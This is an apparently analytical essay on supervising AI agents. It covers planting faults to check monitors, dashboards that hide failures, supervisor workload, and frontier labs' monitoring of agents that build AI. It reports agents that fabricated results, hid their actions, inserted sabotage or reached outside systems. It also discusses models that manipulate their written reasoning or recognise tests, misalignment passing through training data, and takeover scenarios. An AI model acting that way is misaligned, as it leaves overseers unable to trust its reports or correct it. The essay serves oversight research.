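The operator told Ferris and Bonilla, "I don't trust a test just because it passes." To check a test, she deliberately recreated the failure it was meant to catch and confirmed that the test now failed. Mutation testing is a systematic version of this, in which a tool makes many small changes to a program, such as turning "more than" into "at least", and counts how many the tests detect.

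She didn't have to read any code, just as with adding a forbidden link to test a linter. But she did need to be sure the fault was there, and she could confirm that herself only if she could see its effects.

Ferris and Bonilla describe her using this method on tests. It would also have worked on the monitors and reports that misled her. The first column below adapts the four concerns that Ferris and Bonilla drew from the incidents, and the other two suggest how someone in her position could check each one on a staging site:

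| What to confirm | Fault to plant | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor examines the outcome itself | Replace a backup with an empty file | An alert that the backup can't be restored |
| There is evidence that the check ran | Switch off the nightly audit | An alert that the audit is overdue |
| Missing results stay visible | Hold back 30 of 120 results | A report that lists 30 as missing |
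| A wrong result can't cause immediate harm | Run a slow but healthy job | At most, a message to a person |

Someone would have to repeat these drills, because agents keep changing the software and may change the monitors too. The method also covers only failures that somebody has thought of. When the operator confirmed a new failure, she had an agent fix it, look for similar problems elsewhere and record any lesson worth keeping. The agent also added a regression test where it made sense.

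Ferris and Bonilla checked how well the accumulated tests covered known security problems. They compared the project's inventory of checks with four references that nobody had consulted in building it. Two were lists of common risks from OWASP, a software security foundation. The others were a list of 25 dangerous programming weaknesses and the relevant parts of the US health-privacy rules. The existing checks covered 69 of 84 items, or 82.1 percent.

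That is a good result for a project whose operator had no software training, but it measures coverage rather than protection. Several of the project's backup checks couldn't establish that a backup worked. The percentage also gives every item the same weight, so the 15 gaps could be trivial or include the one an attacker would use. The references are public, so the AI models may have learned from them during training.

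The study covers one operator and one platform, with no version built differently for comparison, so it can't show that her methods reduced the number of faults. Ferris and Bonilla also didn't assess whether the platform was secure or complied with the law. The operator had helped create both the platform and the rules for supervising it, so her account may be too favourable. Ferris and Bonilla tried to limit this by concentrating on failures they could find in the records. But if nobody had noticed that a monitor was misleading, there would be no incident record, so there may have been more failures than they found.

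The failures are stronger evidence, because one example is enough to show that a reassuring report can be wrong. The operator always had the authority to order a new backup or stop a release. But while the backup monitors were misleading, she controlled the backups only in name, and nothing on the display would have suggested this.

### What averages hide

A person who supervises dozens of agents sees averages more often than single results, and an average can hide a failing agent. Suppose fifty agents each handle 200 jobs a day. If forty-nine complete 99.5 percent of their jobs correctly and one completes only 60 percent, the average is still 98.7 percent. An easy fix is to display the worst agent's rate beside the average.

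The severity of each failure is harder to account for. Suppose one agent misspells a name in 100 of 10,000 jobs, and each misspelling costs $5 to correct. Its success rate is 99 percent, and its mistakes cost $500 in total. Another agent sends a patient's records to a stranger in 2 of 10,000 jobs, and each incident costs the practice $50,000. Its success rate is 99.98 percent, but its mistakes cost $100,000. A dashboard that ranks agents by success rate would place the second agent above the first.

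A team could weight each failure by the harm it does, but it would have to estimate the harm from failures that haven't happened yet. It would be simpler to list the kinds of failure that must never happen and report each one individually, whatever the average.

Another approach is to show how runs differ. *InconLens* (2026) draws repeated runs of the same task as bands flowing from one milestone to the next, with thicker bands for paths that more runs took. A person can see where the runs split up and where many of them had to recover from a mistake. The designers cut back the detail because experts found an earlier version overwhelming. A failure in one run out of 10,000 would also appear as a very thin band.

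### A dashboard that keeps missing work in the total

*Project Progress Desk* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a dashboard that avoids the mistake in the healthcare practice's pass rate. The team began using it in September 2026, and about 30 people in their laboratory now use it. An agent drafts each project's goal and a checklist of weighted items. Other agents do the work and report each result in a "receipt", a short record that includes supporting files, any obstacle and the next step.

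The dashboard includes unfinished items in the total when it calculates progress. In the demonstration, a set of comparison experiments makes up 30 percent of a project. When an agent reports that the number of finished runs has risen from 17 to 23 out of 30, the project's progress rises from 58.4 to 64.4 percent. A dark bar shows progress backed by receipts, and a lighter one shows an agent's earlier estimate and its date. If a supporting file changes later, the dashboard keeps the last valid figure and flags the project.

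On 3 November, one of the laboratory's workspaces held 36 projects, ten of them blocked or waiting for a decision. A hardware project stood at 25 percent, though a report that counted only completed checks would have shown 100 percent. All 30 checks on its components had passed, but agents hadn't finished integrating and configuring the components, and a storage problem was holding up the quality tests.

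The receipts still come from the agents that did the work. Before accepting one, the dashboard checks that its files are in the project and match a digital fingerprint. This confirms that nobody has altered the files, but not that the agent counted correctly. An agent also chooses the checklist's weights, and a user who never inspects them won't know whether an important item counts for 30 percent or 3. Ye and colleagues so far have evidence only from their own use, and they plan to compare the dashboard with an ordinary project table in a controlled study.

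### How many agents one person can supervise

Sverker Janson, who directs the Centre for Applied AI at the Swedish research institute RISE, can have seven agents' terminal windows open at once. His colleague Adomaitis calls this interface "remarkably poor" because nobody can really see what each agent is doing or how a decision in one window affects the work in another.

A common formula from research on people who control several robots happens to give seven for a plausible case. Its result, called fan-out, is the time an agent can work alone divided by the time it then needs from a person, plus one. If an agent can work for 30 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention, fan-out is 30/5 + 1 = 7, because the person has time to attend to six other agents while the first one works.

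With seven agents, the person has no spare time, because attending to each agent once takes 35 minutes, and by then the first one needs help again. The formula also leaves out the time needed to remember what an agent was doing. If that takes 3 minutes, each agent needs 8 minutes instead of 5, and fan-out falls to 30/8 + 1 = 4.75, so the person can keep up with only four agents.

Agents also don't take turns needing help. Suppose both times vary randomly around their averages of 30 and 5 minutes. Under a standard queueing model with exponential distributions and seven agents, the person is busy 81 percent of the time, yet an agent that needs help waits 8 minutes on average before getting any. On average, about five agents are working and the other two are waiting or getting help.

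Waiting for an answer delays an agent less if it has other work to do. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models many agents sharing one person who is available only some of the time. While an agent waits, it can continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. It can also search existing records, and if it finds the answer there, it withdraws the question. A central program decides which of the remaining questions the person should answer. This makes good use of the person's time, but the person may never hear about a question that an agent settled on its own, correctly or not.

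The biggest problem with fan-out is that it is hard to tell how long an agent can safely work alone. If agents start to go wrong after ten minutes but nobody notices, 30 minutes will seem fine. A supervisor who switches to hourly checks raises fan-out from 7 to 13 without gaining any control over the six extra agents.

People who use several coding agents at once usually run fewer than seven. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 14 researchers and developers who regularly work this way. Eight usually ran three sessions, and most ran two to four, which is close to the three to five that OpenAI's engineers could manage before they lost track. One also described handing small, separate jobs to 20 sessions in the cloud. All 14 found that coordinating and monitoring the agents took real effort. They used spinning icons, extra monitors and their own notes to keep up, but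 sometimes discovered that an agent had been waiting for an answer.

### Do better displays give people more control?

Several experiments have found that a better display helps people look things up. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight participants took an average of 90 seconds to answer questions about what an agent had done, compared with 145 seconds using an existing tool. *Graphectory Viewer* (2026) presents a coding agent's run as a graph. Five participants got 84 percent of the questions right with it and 8 percent with a text-based viewer, but they always used the text-based viewer first, and the questions suited a visual display. *XAgen* made it easier for eight people to find which agent or step in a group had failed.

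Finding information faster doesn't necessarily lead to better judgements. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a redesigned record of an agent's steps, with highlighted text and screenshots and a short summary of its path. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident in their decisions, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. A display that raises confidence without improving accuracy may weaken control, because confident people have less reason to check again.

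Long and colleagues tested a display for several agents at once. Their tool, ParallelPilot, first plans which tasks can run side by side without two agents editing the same file. Its dashboard then shows each task as a card, which is blue while the agent works, yellow when it needs attention and green when it reports that it has finished. The researchers recruited 16 developers, different from those they had interviewed. Each spent up to 20 minutes on a small project with ParallelPilot and up to 20 minutes on another without it, using GitHub Copilot both times. Each project had six tickets, or requested changes. The last four rows below are the developers' own ratings, from 1 to 7:

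| | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed help | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Had a clear picture of overall progress | 3.44 | 6.06 |
| Felt in control | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Interventions succeeded in redirecting the agent | 3.94 | 4.13 |

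The developers worked 63 percent faster and were much more aware of what was going on, but the small gains in the last two rows could easily be due to chance. When Long and colleagues asked which set-up made the agents' output easier to verify, nine developers saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose working without it.

In Endsley's terms, the dashboard clearly improved perception, but the developers may not have understood the work any better. A yellow card shows that an agent has stopped to ask something, but not whether the agent on the blue card beside it is building the wrong thing. One developer noticed "a tendency to just keep going forward" and inspect the work less deeply.

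The tool also removed some useful chores. Two developers said that when they checked each session by hand, working out what the agent was doing reinforced their memory of it. Another described relying on the dashboard as "giving up my internal representation". These comments fit what Endsley and Kiris suspected about the effects of passive processing.

The study had only 16 developers, so it could have missed a real change in how much control they felt they had. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the true change anywhere between a fall of about 0.6 points and a rise of about 1.3. The developers could also have felt in control without being so. They didn't have to review any code, and the researchers checked only that each completed ticket matched a change in the software, so the number of faults that got through is unknown. Because ParallelPilot combines planning, logging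 and a dashboard, the dashboard may account for only part of the extra speed.

People don't always act on alerts, either. Long and colleagues cite an experiment in which 94 percent of more than 100 developers failed to notice sabotage that a coding agent had inserted into their software. Even when a monitor displayed explicit warnings, 56 percent accepted the malicious code. Some said they "didn't dwell on" the alerts.

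Long and colleagues recommend giving people a short path from the overview to the code, decisions and evidence behind it. On ParallelPilot's dashboard, one click opens the agent's terminal. This makes it easier to investigate a yellow card, but a supervisor still needs a reason to open a blue one. Regular random checks would lead supervisors to open blue cards even when the agent hasn't asked for help.

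Managers may want to measure how closely their staff are watching, such as by counting the messages each person sends to agents or how often they open the logs. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people who used AI agents described staying active in a long exchange without thinking about its content. One said that "you do not care what commands or outputs the AI is giving" if it reaches the goal. Judged by message count, that person would seem attentive. A manager could test attention better with the healthcare operator's method, by planting a harmless fault in one agent's work, leaving its card blue, and seeing whether the person at the dashboard finds it.

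## AI companies supervising agents that build AI

Agents at the large AI companies now write research code, monitor training runs and troubleshoot experiments, and the resulting model then does the same jobs for its successor. An agent's mistake may therefore end up in the model that engineers use to find and repair mistakes. If an agent makes a mistake in a shop's payment code, engineers can still find and repair it with tools that the mistake hasn't affected.

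### How a fault could reach the next model

Suppose an agent writes a test of whether a new model admits its mistakes, but the test rewards any answer that sounds candid. Training then produces a model that is good at sounding candid, and the chart of honesty scores goes up. That model helps write the tests for the next model.

A more worrying possibility is misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers didn't want. A misaligned agent that prepares training data or designs tests could pass its aims on to the model being built, and reading the data might not reveal this. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave one model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those sequences also came to prefer owls, although the sequences contained no reference to owls. The effect appeared only when both models started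 from the same or a closely matched base model, but a company may well use one of its models to write training data for a closely related one.

The other difficulty is that an AI company has no outside record to show whether a new model is safe, whereas the online shop can check its agents' claims against the bank's records. The company has to rely on tests that earlier models may have helped to write, and on the behaviour of the new model, which may recognise that it is being tested.

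OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) concedes that the company doesn't yet know how to complete this process safely. It also argues that people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. These are the most important decisions, and how well people can make them depends on what they learn about the agents' work.

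### What the companies disclose

Three companies have published figures on how much of their AI development people still do:

| Company | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight | Research tasks that agents complete with nobody stepping in |
| Google, October 2026 | 88% of code changes | Changes that a person steered or contributed to |
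| Anthropic, August 2026 | 26% of AI research and development | Work in which Claude does most of a task from a broad prompt, under supervision |

OpenAI published its figures in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), and Decrypt, a technology news site, reported Google's in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The companies' figures can't be compared directly because Google counts changes to code, OpenAI counts the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, and Anthropic weights tasks by the time people would spend on them.

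Each figure is more useful for tracking one company over time. OpenAI's agents completed 23 percent of the two-to-four-hour tasks in March and twice that share in October. Anthropic's figure rose from below 1 percent in February to 26 percent. After changes that large in half a year, last winter's arrangements for checking agents' work are probably out of date.

Even a trend can mislead if the mix of work changes, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of jobs monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of jobs writing code to run finished models. If a company had only these two kinds of task and monitoring grew from 10 to 40 percent of the total, overall success would rise from 30 to 47 percent without the agents getting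 better at either.

The figures also depend on who decides that a task succeeded. For its September figures, OpenAI used an AI classifier and left out all cases where the classifier was unsure. A similar omission inflated the pass rate in the healthcare practice's report. Anthropic sorted about 15,000 sampled tasks into 542 categories. Claude then studied how people and AI carried them out, and a separate Claude model rated how automated they were, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). If both models share a misconception about what counts as leading a task, it could affect the whole index.

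### A person somewhere in the process

Google's 88 percent figure is less reassuring than it sounds because it covers both an engineer who worked out a design over two days and one who typed a sentence and accepted the result. It also doesn't show what the other 12 percent of changes did. They could all be spelling corrections in documentation, or some could alter the tests used to decide whether a model is safe to release.

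OpenAI's September report has a more informative measure. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully had needed at least one intervention, so somebody must have followed those tasks closely enough to step in, or at least to answer a question. If that share falls, it will be unclear from the number alone whether the agents have improved or the researchers have stopped looking.

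Researchers have little time to check their agents' work. By October, OpenAI's agents were running for an average of about 46 hours per researcher per day, or 5.7 eight-hour days. A researcher who spent a full eight-hour day supervising them would have ten and a half minutes for each hour of an agent's work. More than two thirds of researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents running at once. OpenAI's product engineers had begun to forget which session was doing what at around that number.

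Researchers also talk to each other less about their problems. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding the sessions. Traffic also dropped on a main channel for technical help. This removes a bottleneck, as OpenAI says, but a team that answers the same question from five colleagues in a week also learns that something in the infrastructure is confusing or faulty. Perhaps nobody learns that if five agents each work around the problem.

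A total can hide the effect of a deliberate restriction. In August, OpenAI restricted work on a model called Astra to higher-security environments, after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to one kind of training and experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which made up for about 85 percent of the fall. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2 percent, so someone watching only the total would have missed the change. The Astra figure alone would have suggested that research had slowed sharply.

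The companies' accounts of where this is leading are also hard to reconcile. The safety report for Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole. A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Part of the conflict may come from the term "recursive self-improvement". Anthropic uses it for AI that develops its successor entirely by itself, while in Kavukcuoglu's interview it seems to mean AI that helps scientists do so. AI can also speed up many parts of a job without speeding up the whole, if the slowest part still depends on a person or on computing power.

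### Fifty transcripts out of 100,000

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies go beyond counting human involvement and publish how well they oversee their agents' actions. It includes Anthropic's own figures.

One system checks actions before agents take them and can block them. In August, agents at Anthropic made more than a billion decisions, and the system blocked about 21,000 of them, or one in 47,000. The rate could be this low because the agents rarely attempt harmful actions or because the system misses many of them. To tell which, an overseer would need to know how many harmful actions got through.

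A second system examines transcripts, the records of what agents did, after the fact. It flags about 100,000 a week for further checks, and around 50 with the highest priority go to a person. This is a sensible use of scarce attention, but people see only about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, and software chooses which ones. If it ranks a serious case too low, a person may never see it.

Reading transcripts at random wouldn't solve this. By the same 3/n rule that applied to StrongDM's test runs, a reviewer who read 3,000 of the remaining transcripts and found nothing wrong could still have missed about 100 serious cases in the week's flagged records. Human review at this scale can show what kinds of things the software flags, but whether rare cases are missed depends on the software.

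Anthropic's experience shows how a review by an AI agent can miss incidents. The company had an agent search roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude might have reached outside systems during security tests, and the agent found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth. Staff found that set in August while assembling records requested by METR, a nonprofit that assesses whether advanced AI systems could cause catastrophes.

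Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those without finding another case as serious. A person spending a minute on each would have needed about 77 working years, so AI review was the only practical choice. As a result, the main evidence that Claude had caused no other incident as serious is Claude's review of its own transcripts.

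Outside investigators run into the same limit. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines misbehavior by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. The records were so large that the investigators delegated much of their analysis to AI agents, which they called "often-unreliable".

Companies can also examine the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warns that this evidence is becoming less dependable because advanced models can manipulate their written reasoning or finish a task without producing any that is useful (summarised in Business Report's *OpenAI’s AI agents are now outworking humans*). He wants AI companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to impose safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

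METR had examined how agents behave inside AI companies before the summer's incidents. For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and much unpublished information. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes 44 documented incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The most relevant here are those in which agents made up results or tried to hide what they had done, because those agents were damaging the evidence that people would use to judge them. The count covers only incidents that someone noticed and reported, so a company with better monitoring might well report more incidents than a company with worse agents.

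### Agreeing that the risk was low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses whether the company's models might cause a catastrophe. Its case on misalignment rests on eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model is "very unlikely". The argument depends more on such misalignment being absent than on anyone's ability to catch it, since Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if the misalignment did exist.

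In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that case for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July. They thought so mainly because they judged the models not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or to its alignment training, which is meant to give models the aims people want. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the methods behind the assessment would detect a higher risk.

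Jurkovic and colleagues also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report. Even a careful reader of that version would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring, with no way to find out.

The strongest reason for thinking the models safe is their limited capability, but that reason is weakening and has to be reassessed with every new model. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), another METR study from that month, adds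 in its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

The terms of these reviews limit what they can establish. The October review was fairly light and relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but did neither. METR saw far more for the November work, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives Anthropic's reason for them, which was to avoid helping other AI developers. Much of the redacted material also had several plausible readings. METR needs good relations with the companies to do this work, and it acknowledges that this has influenced some of its decisions about drafting and redaction.

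In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, says she thinks talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature. She argues that companies don't yet make structured safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or taught it to do well on the tests.

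### When the system under review writes the evidence

Anthropic's risk report contains a section in which Claude reviews the risk assessment. Claude may spot gaps in the arguments about it, and readers can check whether those gaps are real, so its criticism is useful whatever its motives. Its approval is much less useful, since an aligned model and a misaligned one would both have reason to give it.

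AI review is much better at finding problems than at establishing that there are none, which is mostly what a company needs to do when it wants to release a model. A person can read a transcript that Claude flags as dangerous, but if Claude passes 9.2 million transcripts as harmless, nobody can check more than a tiny sample.

People can strengthen such evidence by planting known problems, as the healthcare operator did, or by using models from more than one company, as StrongDM did. METR wants independent researchers to be able to run the models involved in an incident, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier cases. The researchers might even remove part of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. This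 would help with missing examples and withheld data, but it wouldn't give people more time to read, so the evaluators would need AI reviewers too.

### Getting what you measure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes how a whole society could end up in this position. He begins by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from those that aren't. A campaign can learn by trial and error which messages get Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether electing her would help create the kind of society he wants. To judge that, someone has to understand what they are doing and why it should turn out well.

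Christiano argues that machine learning widens the gap between what people can measure and what they care about, because it searches an enormous range of actions for whatever raises a measured score. People will therefore use proxies for what they care about, such as profit, reported crime or a feeling of security. For a while the proxies work and life really improves. Later, the easiest way to raise the score is to interfere with how it is measured. Reported crime falls because victims have given up complaining, or investors believe they are doing good because their advisers are skilled at convincing them. People may try to correct the proxies, but they rely on the same systems to learn what has gone wrong, and anyone who stops using them falls behind competitors. Christiano doesn't expect a single moment when everyone agrees that people have lost control.

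The second half of his essay describes a more active danger. Training selects models that score well, and a model that seeks influence can score well if it recognises that good behaviour is the way to gain it. Such a model would look the same as a trustworthy one until good behaviour stopped helping it gain influence.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control even if no AI system schemes against them. Economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they couldn't run without people. A government funded by taxes on wages needs its citizens to be educated and healthy, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI does the work, generates the tax revenue and staffs the security forces, voters and customers keep their formal rights but lose much of their leverage over institutions. These losses reinforce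 one another, because companies that no longer depend on workers can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion.

Both accounts describe nominal control on a large scale. An AI company is a smaller case with unusually fast feedback. Its proxies are task success rates and alignment scores, and the people who might correct those proxies increasingly get their information through agents.

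### Objections

The economist Robin Hanson replied to Christiano in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) that economists' long-running research on hiring agents who know more than their employers doesn't show losses becoming catastrophic as agents get smarter. People employ lawyers and surgeons whose work they can't judge, and mostly benefit. Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, answer that the largest losses Christiano describes fall outside the relationship between employer and agent, so this research has little bearing on them. A company can get exactly the profit it asked its AI for while everybody else is worse off. Lawyers and surgeons also work under rules that their peers helped write and can enforce, and AI companies are still trying to build the equivalent.

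People often correct bad measures, which is a good reason to doubt that the slide is inevitable. Schools, hospitals and police forces have gamed their targets for decades, and journalists, auditors and members of the public have found them out. This summer OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it meant to release while it tightened its security, so somebody there had enough information to be worried and enough power to stop the work. But this kind of correction needs people who can see the outcome without relying on the system that produced it. Patients know whether they are still ill, but the public has no similar way to tell whether a model's alignment scores are sound.

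One objection to *Gradual Disempowerment* is that people with loyal AI advisers would notice their position weakening and act on the advice. If the advisers were loyal, this would help a great deal. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that knowing about the problem isn't enough when each company or country loses out by acting alone.

### Whether AI can help people understand more

OpenAI argues for going ahead on the grounds that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher. On this view, people have never understood AI models well, and agents that run thousands of experiments could improve that understanding.

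Some evidence suggests that AI can help people judge AI's work. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to write criticisms of summaries. People who read the criticisms found flaws they would otherwise have missed, including flaws in summaries that other people had written to be misleading. The criticisms helped because each one pointed to something a reader could check against the original text.

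Mathematics allows the same kind of checking on a larger scale. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published results from an internal model, including formal versions of many of the proofs. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. The error came out this quickly because every step of a proof can be inspected. A claim that a model has no hidden aims doesn't come with such steps, so alignment researchers would have to invent a form of evidence that can be checked step by step.

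Saunders and colleagues also found signs that even large models could detect flaws that they couldn't, or at least didn't, describe. A person who relies on a model's criticisms therefore still needs their own way to look for problems the model doesn't mention.
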